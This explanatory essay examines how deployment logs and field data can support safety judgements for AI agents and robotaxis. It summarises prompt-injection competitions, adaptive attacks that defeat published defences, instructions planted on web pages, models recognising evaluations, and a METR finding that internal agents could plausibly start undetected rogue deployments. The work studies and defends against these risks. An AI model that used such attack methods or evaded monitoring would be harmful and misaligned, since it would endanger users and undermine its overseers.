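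Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, even though only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models they had originally broken, the Claude and GPT models failed again at least half the time. For Opus 4.5, this means an attack already known to work was roughly a hundred times as likely to succeed as an average attempt. Attackers could therefore do much more harm just by copying one another.

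Some participants reused attacks that worked. One contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. For two other models, successes rose sharply when participants discovered templates that worked widely. Attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, so a developer's agent may face attacks that were developed against a competitor's agent.

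These rates are not forecasts for real products. Participants could see the conversation leading up to their planted text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information that real attackers often lack. But participants had only one turn, so the competition did not test attacks that build up over several turns.

Attackers can also succeed by trying repeatedly. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a single attack on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, eight would have been enough to reach that level. The slower rise suggests that some situations are much easier to attack than others, which an average hides. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

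### Attacks designed to beat a defence

Many evaluations use a fixed set of attacks that researchers collected before the defence existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to each defence. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power to repeatedly propose inputs, score the results and improve the best inputs. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

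The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the attack success rate was 2% on a standard benchmark and 96% with adaptive attacks. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it still makes the same tool calls. Automated search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with it. On a subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all.

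Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could get through, so their results estimate something close to $S^*$. These are still minimum estimates, because a better attacker might do better. They point out that failing to break a defence in testing does not prove that it is robust.

Later work found smaller but still substantial gaps. In tests on one small model in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. The gap on a second model was 11.5 percentage points. Ma, Du and colleagues found a similar difference for whole agents in *ASEval* (2026). In tests on 11 versions of OpenClaw, existing injection techniques triggered a security failure 22.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% for techniques that exploit an agent's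 tools, files and memory. Some of the latter techniques spread a harmful request over several turns, so a check on each message alone would miss it.

A fixed test can even make a useless defence look good. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence added. Any defence tested on that model against the same attack would show a similarly low success rate, even if the defence had no effect.

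Some defences still work when attackers adapt to them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which works outside the model and limits the tools an agent may use. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it did no better, at 2.6%. The test covered one weak model and one family of attacks, and it did not include attacks that use only permitted tools. Still, a rule that blocks a tool applies whatever text the attacker writes, so new wording alone is less of a threat.

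Newer models also resist known attacks much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives an attack success rate of 3.7% without safeguards, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded with Claude Code's auto mode on. These were ten tries at each of 72 scenarios. If tries at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the upper limit on the success rate is about 4% of scenarios instead of 0.4% of attempts. More importantly, the attacks had been tuned on an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result is good evidence about reused attacks but much weaker evidence about attacks developed against auto mode itself.

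### Instructions already planted on the web

Researchers have begun to measure how often real attackers plant instructions in web pages. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions, then checked the matches. They found 12,075 real cases on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in a million. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 cases.

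More than 4,000 of these were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors, so many were not attacks in the usual sense. The largest group, nearly 8,900, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Another 502 demanded positive reviews, and 48 promoted a job candidate. There were 157 meant to make an agent run a command, sometimes a destructive one, and only 13 meant to extract secrets.

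Attackers' choice of targets gives some support to the idea that they respond to what an agent can reach. Job candidates targeted hiring software, while attempts to extract secrets or run commands mainly targeted customer-support agents, which may have access to user data and internal systems. But these groups are small, and the study did not follow any agent as it gained new powers.

Reuse was common: 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases. Some of that reuse is one site repeating text across its own pages, although one template appeared on 1,018 hosts. Reuse doesn't show the templates worked. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing planted instructions, the models followed them at most 8% of the time. That rate came from smaller models reading plain text, and compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved.

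The counts also show why estimates of unseen types can fail with attackers. Of the study's 363 templates, 144 occurred only once. Good–Turing estimation would put the chance that the next case uses a new template at 144/15,387, or just under 1%. This assumes that the next author chooses a template the same way previous authors did. But an attacker whose template stops working will write another, which a search for known phrases may miss.

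Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a similar search of the public web. Google found little sophistication and no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. But malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that growth continued, they would increase tenfold in about two years. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper.

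Neither study can measure $F$ for a particular agent, because an agent doesn't visit pages at random and archives of the public web don't contain private emails, internal documents or pages behind a login. A developer's own traces are the best source for $F$, as long as the grader can recognise both failed attacks and those the agent concealed from the user.

### What logs are good for

Field data can also show attacks that testers did not imagine. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found its first case of someone planting instructions to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer in its monitoring data. A competition whose organisers choose the attackers' goals in advance might never have included this attack.

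Most attackers are also much less skilled than the best possible attacker. In the first year of the invented example, a developer who multiplied the number of attacks by $S^*$ would predict 5 successes in 100,000 sessions, fifty times the true rate. Recent values of $F$ and $S$ are better for estimating next month's harm. Nasr and colleagues likewise accept that detectors help block unsophisticated attacks, even though their own attacks got past every detector they tested.

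Many failed attacks are more informative than many ordinary sessions. If the coding assistant had resisted 10,000 independent attacks, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 0.03% on $S$ for that mix of attacks. The developer could then give the logged attacks to skilled testers as starting points and see how much the testers can improve them.

Such tests also go out of date, so organisers repeat them. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan, which organised the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, repeated it several times in 2026. Gray Swan has also organised a public bounty for attacks on the versions of agents that customers use.

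### Users who come to trust the agent

Ordinary users also respond to an agent, though they mean no harm. If it works well, they may give it harder tasks and check it less. The uneventful sessions that reassure a developer can therefore also lead users to behave differently from how they did in the log.

Perdomo and colleagues formalised this kind of feedback in 2020 as "performative prediction". As *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises it, a prediction that informs decisions changes the distribution it was meant to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performatively stable if it is still accurate after people have acted on it.

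Suppose that the developer publishes a forecast of the coding assistant's harm rate. If the forecast were zero, nobody would check anything and the true rate would be 0.4%. Each increase of 0.1 percentage points in the forecast makes users careful enough to lower the true rate by 0.05 points. With $r$ for the forecast, both in per cent, the true rate is

$$f(r) = 0.4 - 0.5\,r$$

If the developer published a forecast of 0.19%, users would be reassured and take less care, and the harm rate would be 0.305%. If the developer then published 0.305%, users would take more care and the rate would fall to about 0.25%. Each error is half the size of the last, so the forecasts settle at 0.267%, where the forecast equals the resulting rate, $f(r) = r$. That forecast is accurate, but the harm rate may still be unacceptable.

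*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies a simpler case in which a prediction changes only the outcome for the person it concerns. With agents, the requests also change. Developers also release new versions so often that users may never form stable habits. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* questions whether seeking an equilibrium is the right response at all, and recommends continuous engagement by institutions instead.

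There is good evidence that requests change over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying, configuring or otherwise operating software rose from 14% to 21%. The estimated value of an average task, based on freelance marketplace prices for similar work, rose by 27%.

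Suppose that serious harm follows 1 in 10,000 sessions spent operating software and 1 in 100,000 other sessions. The shift from 14% to 21% in the share of sessions spent operating software would raise the overall rate of serious harm from 2.3 to 2.9 in 100,000. Attackers may also have more to gain from more valuable tasks.

The study does not show that growing trust caused the shift. New users joined during those seven months and the models improved, so some of the change may come from different people or from tasks that earlier models could not do. Anthropic also calls its estimates of task value coarse, and valuable tasks aren't necessarily dangerous.

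The evidence on how closely users check the agent is also mixed. Anthropic described the rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users as "a steady accumulation of trust". It added that manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may have been adjusting the settings to their taste. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they partly replace approving actions in advance with stepping in when something looks wrong.

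A later experiment measured how well people check permission requests. Anthropic had a vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and the decline could be due to tiredness as much as trust. Anthropic was also making the case for auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

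If real users behaved like the testers, the decline would matter less than it seems, because the testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. The share they approved would rise from 83% to 95%, an increase of about a seventh. A drop of the same size would matter far more among careful users. If they went from catching 95% of dangerous commands to catching 83%, the number that got through would more than triple.

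In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, although most of the commands are probably safe. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had also created a rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. The coding assistant's 0.1% harm rate after a permission request would not apply to users who had switched the requests off.

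A developer can look for such effects by comparing harm rates between people in their first 10 sessions and people with several hundred. The comparison can mislead because people who stay may be more skilled, or may be the ones the agent never harmed. Following the same people over time removes some of these differences, but the developer will probably have replaced the agent in the meantime.

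## From a field record to a judgement of safety

After 100,000 sessions without an irrecoverable data loss, the coding assistant's developer will want to act on that record. The usual reasoning, which people rarely write down, is that the agent ran many sessions and few ended in harm, so it is safe enough. What counts as safe enough depends on whether the developer wants to keep the agent running as it is, give it wider powers, or replace it with a successor. The same log can justify one of these decisions without justifying the others.

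### Four premises

All three decisions rest on some version of the same four premises.

| Premise | Keep the agent as it is | Give it wider powers | Replace it with a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer detected the harms that occurred | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Future use will resemble past use | Plausible in the short run | False wherever the agent uses the new powers | Doubtful, because people may bring harder tasks |
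| The agent is unchanged | True until the next update | False, because tools and permissions are part of the policy | False |
| There is a limit on the worst harm | Needed | Needed, and the old limit may no longer apply | Needed, and the old limit applies if the successor works under the same restrictions |

The last premise is easy to overlook. A log can limit how often a harm occurs, but not how bad it is when it does. Suppose the agent has completed $n$ sessions without a loss, so the rule of three puts the rate at no more than $3/n$. If each of the next $N$ sessions can lose at most $L$, then with the same 95% confidence

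$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \frac{3}{n} \times N \times L$$

Over the coding assistant's next 100,000 sessions, this allows up to three losses. If each loss costs at most \$10,000 to rebuild, the total is at most \$30,000, which the developer might accept.

Now suppose the developer adds a tool for changing live databases, where one mistake could cost \$10 million. None of the 100,000 logged sessions involved this tool, so $n$ is zero for it and the log sets no limit.

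For a successor, the developer can replace "the agent is unchanged" with the weaker premise that the new agent is no more dangerous than the old one on the same tasks. Replay and sealed test environments can provide evidence for this. The evidence about the successor then comes from the new runs, and the old log supplies the tasks and a harm rate for comparison.

### Waymo's crash record

Self-driving cars are a good test of this reasoning because they have a better field record than any software agent. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 841 fewer, which implies about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures imply 3 instead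 of 58.

Independent researchers reached a similar result with less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It reports that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police.

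This strongly supports letting the cars continue on the streets where they already drive. Injury crashes are hard to miss, and federal rules require companies to report them. Next month's trips will mostly be in the same cities.

The weakest premise is that the agent is unchanged, because Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher interviewed in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), objects that today's car may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting them by version would leave too little data for each. The gap is also large enough that a new version would have to cause injury crashes more than five times as often as the average so far before it lost its advantage over human drivers.

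The record is much less informative about deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes alone. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that the rule of three requires to show that a car is at least as safe as the national average. The right benchmark also varies by place. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) presents Waymo research in which drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. A car that matched the national average would therefore be safer than the average driver in Memphis but more dangerous than the average driver in Boston.

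### The construction zones

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

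Nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so the three cars in the closure added nothing to the crash count. If Waymo's cars had entered a thousand closures without hitting anyone, the 82% figure would be the same. Similarly, a coding assistant's developer who counted only lost data would miss the 2,000 dangerous-looking commands that users refused.

The crash comparison also concerns different roads. Waymo leaves freeways out of its human benchmark because, it says, it still has few freeway miles. It did not offer passengers freeway trips in California until November 2025. By the time of the ban, it allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

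Waymo's breakdown by type of crash gives some idea of how much the kind of road could matter. These are the crashes with injuries:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Other listed types | 258 | 48 | −81% |

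Freeways have no ordinary intersections and very few pedestrians or cyclists. Without those three rows, the reduction falls from 82% to about 68%, so much of Waymo's advantage comes from situations that are rare on freeways. The 68% figure isn't a forecast for freeways, because the remaining crashes still happened on city streets at city speeds.

Proving an advantage on freeways would also take longer. In the research CleanTechnica presents, fatal crash rates were 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways. A self-driving car therefore has to beat a lower human rate on freeways, which takes about 2.3 times as many miles if the car has no fatal crashes.

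A different kind of field data did give a warning about construction zones. It was a count of closures entered, with or without a crash, which was the right record for this hazard. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reported 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May. Waymo recalled the software, stopped freeway rides and gradually brought them back from late July. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the DMV based its freeway ban on "recurring incursions" that continued after the corrective actions. Each software fix also changed the agent, so only miles driven afterwards could show whether the fix had worked.

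The ban is consistent with the 82%. Waymo's cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, so California in effect accepted the case for continuing there and rejected it for freeways. The incidents don't show that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers on freeways, because human drivers also enter construction closures and a fair comparison would need the rate for both.

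### Field evidence in developers' risk reports

AI developers have less to work with, because no agency publishes figures on how often people destroy files, and agents are updated even more often than cars' software. Developers still have good reason to use deployment evidence, because models can recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that this ability undermines the conclusions people draw from evaluations unless developers counter it.

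In 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work or oversight. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version. According to METR's summary, one general claim in Anthropic's case rests on an alignment assessment that combined simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings, external testing, and monitoring of use inside Anthropic and in external pilots. It is reasonable that field data are only one part of the case, because pilot use mostly consists of ordinary work, and a model that would sabotage something only in unusual circumstances could complete all of it without incident.

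Anthropic also claims that any model it trains in the near future under its current standard practices is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own. It makes a related argument about Opus 4.6 in an appendix to its February 2026 risk report. There it cites the model's continuity with past models as evidence against deception that would undermine evaluations, and as a reason to expect less risk from differences between testing and deployment.

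Continuity, the premise that a new version is no less safe than the old one, is a sensible replacement for the premise that the agent is unchanged, but engineers need to be very confident in it. In a calculation by Zhao and colleagues for a self-driving car, engineers who were only 80% sure of it needed the new version to drive more miles than the old version had driven. The premise is weakest for capabilities that the new model's predecessors lacked.

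METR was more critical of the February report's section on the risk that AI might automate AI research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its own staff used the model, which is also a kind of field data. METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It found the survey uninformative about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic framed them, and earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Even people who know an agent well from daily use may misjudge how much faster it makes them.

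METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites general impressions of Opus 4.6's abilities from its public deployment as evidence, alongside test results and some of Anthropic's internal monitoring data. Such impressions are better evidence of ability than of safety, because one impressive piece of work shows that a model can do something, while months without a disaster show only that disasters are not common.

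Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, described gaps in the detection of harm. Its monitoring did not cover all agentic use and could be disabled in simple ways. After automated filtering, about 50 sessions a week went to specialists for manual review. Publishing such gaps helps outsiders judge a clean record. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the blog thezvi, took a moderately positive view of the report overall, assuming Anthropic had not silently left out the worst.

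METR also studied agents that AI companies use internally. In a pilot assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. A company could not refute this by pointing out that its logs contain no rogue deployment. If one existed, nobody at the company would know about it, so the premise that the developer detected the harms would already be false.

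The agent break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026 arose in cybersecurity tests, a setting that ordinary customer traffic does not contain.

### Logs and incidents in law

Some laws now require developers to keep field data and use it in reports. Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Its provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months and run a "post-market monitoring" system, which collects and analyses data on how the product performs in use. Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

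These duties apply to certain listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They probably don't cover an ordinary coding assistant. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours. Both laws target extreme risks. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes, for example, death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. An agent wiping a customer's database would normally fall outside that definition, so these reports will not show how often ordinary agents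 fail.

Incident reports also can't give a failure rate without a count of sessions. Road safety researchers already have this problem, because American rules require companies to report driverless crashes but not miles driven. IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily, but not for its competitors. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the current system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. An incident-reporting law for agents would be more informative if it also required developers to report the number of sessions, broken down by what the agent had permission to do.

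Even when developers keep logs, the logs may be inadequate. Solozobov cites work by Nian and colleagues, who found that agents' records often omit or poorly represent errors, retries, approvals and handovers between agents, and that developers seldom protect the records against silent changes. A developer could have six months of such logs and still be unable to show who approved a deletion.

California's new rules for autonomous vehicles go further by requiring testing in stages. Fredly (2026) reported in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that manufacturers must test first with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to deploy. Each stage requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

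For light vehicles, 50,000 miles per phase is far too few to show that a car is safe. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 in 50,000. A car as dangerous as the average human driver would have about an 83% chance of finishing a phase without an injury crash. The mileage can expose common problems, such as a car that stops at every puddle, but most of the evidence for safety has to come from elsewhere. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says that the rules also strengthen the criteria for safety readiness in the permitting process. Waymo decides beforehand whether a new release is safe enough through a safety case, a structured argument with evidence from tests and engineering. It uses crash statistics only as a later check.

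### Releasing in stages

Staged release means giving an agent a little more use or power at a time, and moving to the next stage only when the record from the current one supports it. This can keep the possible loss small while the developer collects the missing evidence, although the log still can't show how the agent would use a power it has never had.

The developer can use the formula for the expected loss to set the limits. Suppose the developer wants to let the coding assistant change live databases. A separate program saves a copy before each change and limits how many records the assistant can touch, which caps the loss from any one session. The table assumes that every stage ends without a loss, and it bounds the failure rate using only sessions from the previous stage.

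| Stage | Sessions | Most that one session can lose | Upper limit on the failure rate | Upper limit on the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | \$1,000 | None | \$100,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | \$1,000 | 3% | \$30,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | \$1,000 | 0.3% | \$30,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | \$10,000 | 0.03% | \$30,000 |

In the first stage, the developer has no record and relies entirely on keeping the number of sessions small and capping each loss. After that, the developer can make each stage ten times larger without raising the limit on the expected loss. In the fourth stage, the developer uses the better record to raise the cap instead of the number of sessions. Doing both would raise the limit to \$300,000.

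A loss at any stage changes the plan. One loss in the 1,000 sessions of the second stage would raise the upper limit on the rate from 0.3% to about 0.47%, so the third stage would have to shrink from 10,000 sessions to about 6,300 to stay within \$30,000. If the developer fixes the fault instead, the repaired assistant is a new agent, and its count starts again unless there is good evidence that the repair introduced nothing worse.

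The developer also has to choose what ends a stage. It would be better to stop the expansion after losses and also after near misses, such as a change that the assistant had to undo using the saved copy. Waiting for a loss would repeat the mistake of counting only crashes. Each stage should last long enough for slow harms to surface.

Early users can make a stage look safer than the next one will be. If the first 1,000 sessions come from volunteers with tidy databases and good backups, their failure rate is weak evidence of everyone else's. Choosing users at random from those who would get the tool in the next stage solves much of this problem, though people may still become less careful once the tool is no longer new.

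Waymo's experience partly supports expanding in stages. The company expands through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, and it had opened freeways in only some of its areas. The construction-zone problem came to light before anyone was hurt, and the company could withdraw from freeways without stopping its service elsewhere. But the return to freeways after the first pause was also a stage, and Waymo began it before the fix was good enough.

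Limits work best when they don't depend on the agent's own judgement. Under California's new rules, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that autonomous vehicles must leave and stay out of. Similarly, the program that saves a copy before each change a coding assistant makes limits the damage from both the assistant's honest mistakes and an attacker's planted instructions, as long as the assistant cannot switch the program off or delete the copies.

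However, a cap on each session does not limit the total loss. The expected losses in the table rest on the assumption that failures are independent, but an attack that works in one session may work in thousands on the same day. If 10,000 sessions in the third stage each lost \$1,000, the total loss would be \$10 million. To prevent this, the developer also needs to limit how many databases the assistant can change before someone checks the earlier changes.
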